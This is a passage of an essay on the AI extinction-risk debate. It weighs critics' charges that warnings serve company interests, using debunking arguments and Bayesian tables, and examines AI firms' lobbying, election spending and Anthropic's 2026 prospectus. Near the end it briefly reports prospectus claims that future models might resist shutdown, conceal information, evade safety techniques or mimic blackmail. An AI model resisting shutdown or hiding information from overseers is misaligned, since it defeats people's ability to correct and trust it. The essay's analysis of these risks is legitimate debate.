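*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups: a problem statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The problem statement calls for an international "off switch" that would let governments halt AI development. Andreessen wants free markets and as little regulation as possible. DAIR wants researchers to plan and publish their work together with the communities it affects, pay those communities for taking part, and refuse to build harmful systems.

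The table draws on this comparison, but its safety column covers a wider range of views because most safety researchers are less certain of doom than Yudkowsky. The last column combines Kasirzadeh's view with that of Kulveit and colleagues.

| | Mainstream AI safety | Critical AI scholars | Accelerationists | Bridging view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | Bias, surveillance, exploited labour | Stagnation, and the loss of the progress AI could bring | Institutions that stop serving people or collapse |
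| Cause | A race to build powerful AI whose goals nobody can ensure | Unequal power, which AI entrenches | Fear and regulation | Smaller harms and commercial pressures that reinforce one another |
| Who is responsible | AI companies, and governments that let them race | Those who build, buy and profit from harmful systems | Regulators and pessimists | Companies, governments and users who each follow their own incentives |
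| Preferred remedy | Alignment research, testing, and limits on the most advanced AI | Regulation, community control, refusal to build | Free markets | Monitoring in every sector, human oversight, and control of the most advanced AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor fall outside these groups. Like the critics, they are interested in how organisations use AI, and like the accelerationists, they expect large benefits from it. They also take catastrophic risks seriously enough to want society to prepare for them.

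Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems unfair to DAIR, which says that people can reshape or reject AI, and to anyone else who issues a conditional warning. Someone who says a house will burn down unless somebody calls the fire brigade isn't a fatalist. The criticism applies better to the suggestion that only one remedy could work.

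Oldenburg and Papyshev would instead govern by results. Officials would record what goes wrong with AI, try out rules on a small scale, revise them, and give people who have been harmed a way to complain and get compensation. This approach suits harms such as wrongful arrests, which happen repeatedly and leave victims who can testify, but extinction would leave nobody to revise the rules. They reply that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, and that most AI failures so far have also been visible and correctable. They concede that a catastrophic AI failure might be final, and they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear regulation holds.

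### Remedies with support from both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor think agreeing on policy is more important than agreeing on beliefs. In 2025 they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose forecast they reject. Three remedies have some support from both safety researchers and their critics, though each side would use them differently.

Liability means that a company pays for the harm its AI causes. It could cover both a false arrest and an attack by escaped agents, and it doesn't require a court to predict superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite evidence that only a small number of AI incidents currently lead to compensation, usually under other laws, such as intellectual property law. Liability is a weak defence against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, but companies that had to pay for small disasters would have a reason to prevent some of the larger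 ones.

Even some people who think the fear of extinction is absurd support outside testing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects a treaty to ban superintelligence and calls the idea of machines wiping out humanity a "terrifying fantasy", but it also says independent experts should monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Critics and safety researchers disagree about what the testers should look for and who they should be. Safety researchers want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Critics also want to know whom it treats unfairly, and may not trust testers who are close friends with the developers.

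The critics and AI safety researchers agree least about limits on development. Yudkowsky would stop work on superintelligence but might leave a biased hiring program alone, while DAIR would refuse to build either. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions, but a review in the online legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. A legislator could therefore accept their argument about superintelligence and still regulate AI strictly.

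### The statement of October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the prominent American right-wing populists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

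This group is hard to describe as a Californian subculture. The statement also answers two of the critics' complaints. It treats superintelligence as something people can decide not to build, whereas O'Sullivan accuses the industry of making it seem inevitable. It also requires public support as well as scientific consensus, so the decision would not be left to engineers. Its preamble mentions lost livelihoods and civil liberties alongside extinction, so signers didn't have to rank these concerns.

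The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's warning in 2023, but they had not signed the institute's statement when it was released. The statement would have stopped their most ambitious work, while the 2023 warning was a call to take a risk seriously.

The statement gained such a range of supporters partly because it left out the details. It doesn't explain how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before it existed, which is a serious problem if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the concept is incoherent. It also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. Bannon and Robinson, a former United Nations human rights commissioner, probably disagree about whether an international body should do it.

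### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

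Consumer groups normally use such laws against misleading advertisements and hidden fees, so the suit applies a familiar tool of the companies' critics to the danger that AI safety researchers fear most. Seymour calls the warnings a sales pitch, but the plaintiffs can use them as evidence against the companies.

The plaintiffs don't have to settle whether the executives were sincere, because the executives must either explain why their companies kept going despite the warnings or admit that they exaggerated and misled the public. A better defence for the companies is that they were warning about future systems, not the ones they sell today. A judge could accept that defence and still fully believe the warnings, because a law about unfair business practices may not cover a product that doesn't exist yet.

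## Whether the origin or use of a belief counts against its truth

The non-profits that sued the AI companies in November 2026 cite the executives' own warnings against the companies. Many critics dismiss the same warnings because of where the fear comes from or who profits from it. If the companies gain from the fear, it doesn't follow that the danger isn't real, though their word may well be poor evidence of it.

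### The genetic fallacy

Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered similar bans much later, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow in the Nazis' footsteps. The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses this story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) to illustrate the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief merely by its origin. The link to the Nazis doesn't weaken the evidence that smoking is harmful.

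Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. In a book published four years later, Hans Reichenbach separated the question of how someone arrived at a theory from whether the theory is justified. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, explains that Reichenbach seems to have had a personal reason for insisting on this. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

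A belief's origin, whether respectable or shameful, does not prove whether it is true. People who believe superintelligence is dangerous often trace the idea to Turing, Wiener and Good, but brilliant people have made wrong predictions about the future before.

### Debunking arguments

The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. Boudry's best example is the Ouija board. People put their hands on a glass, and it spells out messages that none of them feels they are writing, so some of them conclude that a ghost is moving it. Psychologists have found that tiny muscle movements, which people make without noticing, are enough to move the glass. It would move in the same way if there were no ghosts, so its movement is no reason to believe in them, though this doesn't prove that they don't exist.

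Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It uses what explains a belief to draw a conclusion about how well supported the belief is, and *Debunking arguments* (2019) finds the same structure in disputes about morality, religion, colour and mathematics. In its simplest form, the argument is that if people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is no evidence for it. According to Morris, discovering the source of a belief can never establish that the belief is false, but it can show that the belief rests on irrelevant grounds.

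Boudry thinks talk of a "genetic fallacy" makes people too quick to reject arguments based on a belief's origin. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA could still be listening. Boudry thinks a belief's history is irrelevant only when there is rock-solid independent evidence for the belief, as there is for the harms of smoking.

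Nobody has evidence of that quality about a machine that doesn't exist yet, so critics are entitled to ask where the fear of superintelligence comes from. The answer should matter more to people who rely more on trust. Someone who has worked through the argument for extinction risk and found each step convincing doesn't need Hinton's word for it, but most people haven't done that. A senator who cites Hinton's estimate is trusting him, and has good reason to care whether Hinton is reliable.

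### How much an interested warning is worth

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and then somebody warns you about it. How far you should raise your estimate depends on how likely this person was to warn you if the danger is real and how likely they were to warn you if it isn't.

Suppose 1,000 technologies look equally worrying to you, and 50 of them are dangerous. Someone who gains from alarm warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. That makes 40 true warnings and 570 false ones, so a warning should raise the probability you assign to a technology being dangerous from 5% to about 6.6% (40 in 610).

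A disinterested party is just as likely to warn about a dangerous technology but warns about only 10% of harmless ones. You then hear 40 true warnings and 95 false ones, so a warning should raise your estimate of the probability that a technology is dangerous to about 30%. The table also includes someone who is equally likely to warn whether or not the technology is dangerous, and someone who loses money by warning and so seldom warns about a harmless technology.

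| Who gives the warning | Probability of warning if the danger is real | Probability of warning if it isn't | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interested party | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6% |
| A disinterested party | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Someone who warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 34% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for others. A warning from someone who benefits from alarm is much weaker evidence of danger, but that benefit doesn't make the danger less likely. If you thought an executive was disinterested and raised your estimate from 5% to 30%, learning that the executive owns shares should bring it down to 6.6%, not below the 5% you started with.

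A warning could lower your estimate below 5% only if people were more likely to give it when the danger isn't real than when it is. A critic might believe this of AI companies, perhaps thinking that they talk about extinction most when their products disappoint. That theory is coherent, but it needs evidence about how the companies behave. The assumption that warnings are profitable also needs evidence. If warnings cost a company more than they bring in, the company belongs in the last row of the table, and its warnings deserve more weight than a stranger's.

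Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, but the relationship is not evidence that Aksel played badly.

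Ballantyne then supposes that the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, which makes it much less clear that you should ignore him. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position, because they have a stake in the technology and also know it better than most outsiders. A critic who mentions only their stake leaves out their knowledge, which also bears on how much to trust their testimony.

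### What each charge attacks

Critics of AI safety can challenge the testimony of people who warn of extinction risk, their choice of topic, or their argument. Bad testimony is a reason to stop relying on those people. A skewed choice of topic is a reason to look at what they have neglected. To show that the argument fails, a critic has to find a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.

The eugenic lineage mainly concerns the choice of topic. It may help explain why some founders wanted to build a general intelligence, and why Bostrom counted a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. It is less clear how this lineage would lead people to believe falsely that AI will escape control. It could most easily have distorted the step in the argument from intelligence to power, since someone who thinks IQ decides who succeeds in life may overestimate what a more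 intelligent machine could do. That possibility is worth checking, but a critic would have to show that intelligence brings less power than Bostrom thinks, and could do so without mentioning eugenics.

The charge that a belief serves a company's interests is a reason to doubt the people who testify to it. It is strong against a chief executive who owns shares, weaker against Coxon, who gave up his equity, and has almost no force against an argument that Good published in 1965. It is strongest against a different belief, that a particular company should build superintelligence because its rivals would be less careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Ugur Aytac and Enzo Rossi that powerful people's justifications of themselves tend to be poor because their power shields them from challenge. The extinction warning has had no such protection, since critics including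 Steven Pinker and the president have attacked it. A company's claim to be the safest builder probably gets less scrutiny, because many of the people who know enough to dispute it work for the company.

The narrowness of the field affects the choice of topic, as Crawford said, but it also affects how much weight testimony deserves. Suppose ten interested people warn you, each with the probabilities in the first row of the table. If they reached their opinions independently, the ten warnings should raise your estimate from 5% to about 48%. If they all hold the opinion because they read the same books and have the same friends, the ten warnings are little more evidence than one, and your estimate should rise only to about 6.6%.

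Researchers whom donors chose for fearing superintelligence may all be honest, but their opinions still count for less as evidence. Ballantyne gives the example of a wise juror, who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who favour the client's side. The juror can discount those experts' testimony without thinking that any of them is biased.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who hold a belief only because of social facts that give them no reason to hold it, and who would drop it if they learned of those facts. AI safety researchers can ask whether this describes them. They know who funds them and where they met their friends, and most of them still fear superintelligence. This suggests that their belief doesn't depend on ignorance of its social causes, although people are good at finding reasons to keep an opinion they already have.

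The religious comparison, as critics usually make it, is a rather weak reason to doubt testimony about the danger of superintelligence, because a resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't show what causes the fear. To debunk the fear, a critic would have to identify something that makes people afraid of superintelligence whether or not it is dangerous.

Boudry mentions a theory from the cognitive science of religion that people are too quick to detect minds around them, because our ancestors could survive a false alarm much more easily than an unnoticed enemy. People hear a rustle in the leaves and feel that somebody is there. Boudry uses this to explain belief in gods, but a critic could say that people who see a scheming mind in a language model are making the same mistake. This is a much better objection than a list of parallels with the apocalypse, and it may well explain some people's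 reactions to chatbots. But it doesn't refute the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system choose actions that achieve a goal. A chess program does this when it picks winning moves, whether or not its opponent imagines a mind inside it.

### Critics have interests too

If interests weaken testimony, they also weaken the testimony of Andreessen, Trump and O'Connell. Others have less obvious interests. A company that has fallen behind has a reason to call the leader's warnings a ploy. A government has a reason to understate the danger if it wants its country to dominate AI, or to exaggerate it if it wants more control over companies. Researchers who study present harms compete with AI safety for grants and attention. Bender and Hanna had a book to sell in 2025, as did Yudkowsky and Soares.

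The same calculation works for denials. Suppose an investor has a 0.9 probability of calling AI safe if it is safe, and a 0.8 probability of calling it safe if it is dangerous. The investor's reassurance should lower your estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%.

Most people apply this reasoning more strictly to their opponents than to themselves. Ballantyne reviews the psychological research on this "bias blind spot". We judge other people's bias by their behavior but our own by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. We also tend to assume that anyone objective would agree with us. In one experiment, American and Canadian students thought the US president was more self-interested if they disagreed with his decision to invade Iraq than if they agreed with it.

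Ballantyne compares a biased thinker to a pilot flying so high that she may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her even if they are nonsense, so she needs an oxygen detector, and checking them again won't help. An equivalent detector for bias is hard to find. Written forecasts with dates may be the nearest thing in the AI debate, because forecasters can't easily reinterpret them later.

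Ballantyne also warns against dismissing opponents with circular reasoning. Someone who reasons "I am right about this, so anyone as well informed who disagrees must be biased" could use that reply against anybody and would never have to change their mind. Both sides do something like this. Krueger told Heaven that sceptics of AGI were denying the obvious, and Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) a ruse. Either accusation could be correct, but an accusation based only on the disagreement is no reason to reject the other side's view.

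Srinivasan shows that the problem extends beyond money. Suppose a critic tells a feminist that she holds her views only because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She replies that she holds them because she has reflected on women's experiences. The critic says that this reply assumes feminism is true, and there seems to be no neutral way to settle who is right about how she formed her views. The critic also risks refuting himself, because his own views about what counts as knowledge depend on where he studied.

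The same exchange happens over AI. A critic says that researchers fear superintelligence because they spent their twenties on LessWrong, and the researchers answer that they fear it because they examined the arguments there. They could add that the critic would probably be less sceptical after a different education. Comparing biographies can't settle the dispute, because to show that one education was better, both sides would still have to discuss how AI systems work and what those systems are likely to do.

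That discussion has some chance of success. Srinivasan contrasts religious disagreements, where more evidence seldom converts anyone, with the case of William Paley, who believed that God had designed living things and died before Darwin was born. Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. The dispute about AI looks more like Paley's case, at least if Koçak and colleagues are right that the two sides disagree mostly about forecasts and causes. But the most decisive evidence could arrive too late to be useful.

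The symmetry also does not make all witnesses equally unreliable, because an executive with a fortune in shares has a much larger stake than a lecturer who has published a book. Buchanan and Levinson suggest looking at people who recognized the prejudices of their own society, such as the first British abolitionists. In their account, such people could leave their group without ruinous losses, had some influence over others, and cared a great deal about being moral. Hinton probably fits this description, as do many tenured professors who attack the AI industry. Buchanan and Levinson think these pioneers tend to be privileged, which is a mild problem for anyone who distrusts affluent people on principle.

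### Criticising a belief without calling it false

A critical theorist can reply that ideology critique concerns a belief's effects on society, so a critic doesn't have to show that the belief is false. Srinivasan finds this approach in Nietzsche and Foucault, and in the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights. Moyn argues that talk of human rights, which became widespread in the 1970s, helped to justify Western interventions abroad. He also thinks it allowed inequality to grow, because it is about whether everyone has enough and not about how much more some people have.

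The philosopher John Tasioulas objected to Moyn's critique of human rights, saying that one might as well complain that justice or love hasn't done enough to transform the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is attributing the idea's success to its usefulness to powerful people, not blaming it for its failures. He can do that and still believe in human rights himself. O'Sullivan could likewise accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still object to how companies use that possibility.

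This is the best version of the ideology charge, and the calculation above does not refute it. A smoke-alarm salesman who says that house fires kill people is telling the truth, but a buyer may still want advice from the fire brigade. Similarly, a critic can accept the warning about AI and still demand that somebody other than the companies decide what to do about it.

But a critic who sets aside whether the warning is true can't tell a worried parent that there is nothing to fear, or tell a legislator that a treaty on superintelligence would be a waste of effort. Those are claims about the danger, and an account of who benefits from the warning doesn't support them.

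The critic also can't fully judge the belief's effects without asking whether it is true. Suppose the fear of extinction draws money and attention away from people who lost their benefits because of a faulty computer program. This is simply a loss to them if superintelligence is a fantasy, but if it is a real threat and the money helps prevent it, they are among the people saved. They may still have a just complaint about how their government treats them, but the overall effect of the belief is very different.

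Some scholars of ideology also doubt the functional approach. Morris thinks it encourages cynicism and political indifference when critics pursue it without regard to truth. Roberts's *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, an essay sympathetic to radical politics, calls the textbook theory that false beliefs exist because they serve the ruling class "worthless", partly because it explains so little about how power works. Critics must also believe some things are true themselves, including that the warnings benefit the companies and that the arrangement they sustain is unjust.

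Few critics of AI safety accept the restriction. Most, like O'Sullivan and Andreessen, also dispute the danger itself. They are entitled to, but doing so requires evidence about the technology, and a history of the people who fear it is not a substitute.

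## Whether AI companies act as if extinction warnings help them

The claim that extinction warnings serve AI companies can be tested against how those companies behave, using evidence such as their lobbying letters, campaign donations and share prospectuses. If the warnings help them, companies should repeat them to investors and legislators, where they would help most. Companies should also welcome the laws that result from this fear, at least when those laws hurt smaller rivals. Some companies do a little of this, and others do the opposite.

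### Laws in Europe, California and New York

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that developers of powerful AI models should need a government licence. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules. According to documents that Time magazine published that June, the company told EU officials in 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. OpenAI didn't want the AI Act to class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act doesn't. O'Sullivan would expect a company to raise alarm about future machines while reassuring regulators about its current product. But the alarm and the reassurance could both be sincere, since GPT-3 was far too weak to threaten humanity.

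In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is the best test of the regulatory capture theory, which holds that large AI companies encourage fear of AI so that regulation will burden their small rivals. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a large company with that motive had little to gain from it. Developers of those models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe therefore had good reason to support the bill.

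OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

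Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop plans for a state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted several of its changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company from within the AI safety movement, complains in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic for the most part didn't even support the bill. His complaint is fair, since the letter stopped short of an endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

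A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so the law required little new work from Anthropic and made its competitors publish the same kind of information. That commercial advantage gives some support to David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it hardly shuts out start-ups.

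New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill on the same subject, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote on X that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Clark's claim clearly false and accuses Anthropic of working to weaken regulation while publicly appearing to support it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to California's law in December 2025.

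The evidence most awkward for Anthropic is a bill it drafted. In June 2025 Amodei attacked a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing congressional staff a draft federal law that would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the company's record, adds that under the draft only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and that it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

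Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law. The draft would still have given the federal government a way to stop a dangerous model. But it was weaker than a reader of Amodei's essays would expect, and the public saw it only because somebody leaked it.

### Who pays for elections

People with money in AI have spent far more on electing opponents of strict regulation than Anthropic has on electing supporters. Leading the Future, a political spending group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of light national rules, and the first politician it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act.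 The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want safeguards on AI. Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times that amount, although Public First Action has other donors.

| | On extinction | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Election money by early 2026 |
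|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Has mostly played it down | Opposed | Lobbied against | $65 million planned for state races |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Its co-founder calls the fear a cult | Opposed | Objected to state-by-state rules | A main backer of Leading the Future |
| OpenAI | Has shifted | Opposed | Lobbied against | Its president backs Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Stresses it | Gave a qualified yes after changes | Endorsed | $20 million to Public First Action |

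Andreessen is paying to defeat politicians who take the risk of extinction seriously, which would be strange if he thought fear of extinction made his investments more valuable. Meta boasts that superintelligence is coming but doesn't tell anyone to fear it, which is also a problem for the theory that extinction warnings are advertising.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret, but it seems to have been most willing to ask for rules when nobody was about to impose them. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman published an essay asking every leading developer to promise never to build a superintelligence that people couldn't control. Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Tech Trenches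 points out that the essay sets no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### How tobacco and oil companies behaved

Companies that sell something dangerous usually deny it. In 1954, American tobacco companies said in advertisements in hundreds of newspapers that they did not believe their products were injurious to health. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on climate models. Fear of their products would have driven away customers and led to lawsuits and regulation. Meta and Andreessen are behaving like Exxon and the tobacco companies, but Anthropic is not.

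Critics can reply that a cigarette doesn't become more useful by being deadlier, but a machine capable of defeating humanity could presumably do a lot of profitable work. So the comparison doesn't refute O'Connell's theory about investors, though it does show that a warning from the seller is unusual enough to need an explanation.

In the tobacco and oil cases, the proof of deception was internal documents showing that the companies were more worried in private than in public. To prove that AI executives exaggerate the danger, a critic would need evidence that they are less worried in private, and the private messages made public so far don't show that. In a May 2015 email released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly couldn't, so somebody other than Google should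 do it first. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so it had no product to advertise. The email suggests that Altman was sincerely worried and that he already saw the worry as a reason to start a company.

### What warnings bring in

The claim that warnings attract investment has the least evidence. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of existential risk causes investment in AI and concluded that there is none. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both that increase and the growing worry about existential risk.

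The evidence on recruitment is much better, because it comes from Anthropic's own chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's hires joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will adopt the practice too. Samin describes this as a trick in which Anthropic says the right words in public to attract effective altruists and rationalists. A reputation for caution isn't the same as a habit of predicting extinction, but Anthropic would find it hard to have that reputation without explaining what it is being cautious about.

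Emphasising safety also helps Anthropic stand out from its competitors. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes safety as the centre of the company's brand. When accused of exaggerating for business reasons, Amodei replied that people can already check some of his claims and will have to wait to judge others. Waiting is a poor way to test a prediction of extinction, because if the prediction came true it would be too late to act on it.

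Warnings have brought the companies attention from governments but less influence than critics suggest. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused and that a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. If the warning was meant to get governments to write rules that suited the companies, it failed with the two that mattered most, the United States and China.

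### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. Investors bought the shares even though the prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

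Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) noted that few public companies, if any, had suggested that their technology might cause human extinction. The prospectus also says that future models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, which could make it harder for Anthropic to identify their goals. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the more practical concern that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

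Part of the explanation is that American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main things that could make them a bad investment, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Amodei and Hubinger had already given their estimates of the risk in public, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's took up 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages, but SpaceX's had also filled 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

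The website The State of AI argues that the passage deserves more weight than an interview, because Anthropic can be sued over a false prospectus. That argument holds for factual claims. But companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves, so the passage isn't strong evidence that Anthropic's executives believe in the danger or that they are advertising.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, accuses Anthropic of playing it down to sound like a normal company. If Anthropic's executives thought that fear of extinction raised the company's valuation, we'd expect them to emphasise it more in a document that serious investors read.

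The founders' letter in the same filing fits the critics' theory better. In it, the founders tell shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Here the danger helps convey how powerful the product is, as O'Connell describes. Luccioni and LaCroix would add that promises and warnings justify the same spending, since the promise gives investors a reason to fund AI and the warning a reason to fund a careful company to build it.

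Investors could also see that Anthropic's caution had limits. The company told them that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Anthropic also said that its revenue depends on releasing new models. Even so, Axios had predicted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors would value the shares less because the company has a legal duty to weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against their interests. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for the shares without that duty or the warnings.

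### What warnings cost

Extinction warnings have some clear drawbacks for AI companies, including Coxon's resignation and Public Citizen's lawsuit, which quotes the warnings. Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company that repeatedly warns that its industry might kill people is surely making that backlash more likely.

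Anthropic also lost business by refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle, though this principle had little to do with extinction.

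On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved more than 100 staff from developing new capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

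The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said that AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible.

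The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might give an extra year or two.

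None of these figures measures how much the delay hurts Anthropic. A company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay barely changes when the world becomes dangerous. Amodei has said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, a further six weeks isn't trivial.

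Tech Trenches suspects a publicity exercise. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it changed, and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the essay. Tech Trenches concedes that the rise may have come from funds that track a major index, which had to buy the stock that day. But investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

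It also notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and fundraising. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company has such events so often. Between Amodei's two essays on slowing down, it released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about an 86% chance of falling that close to one.

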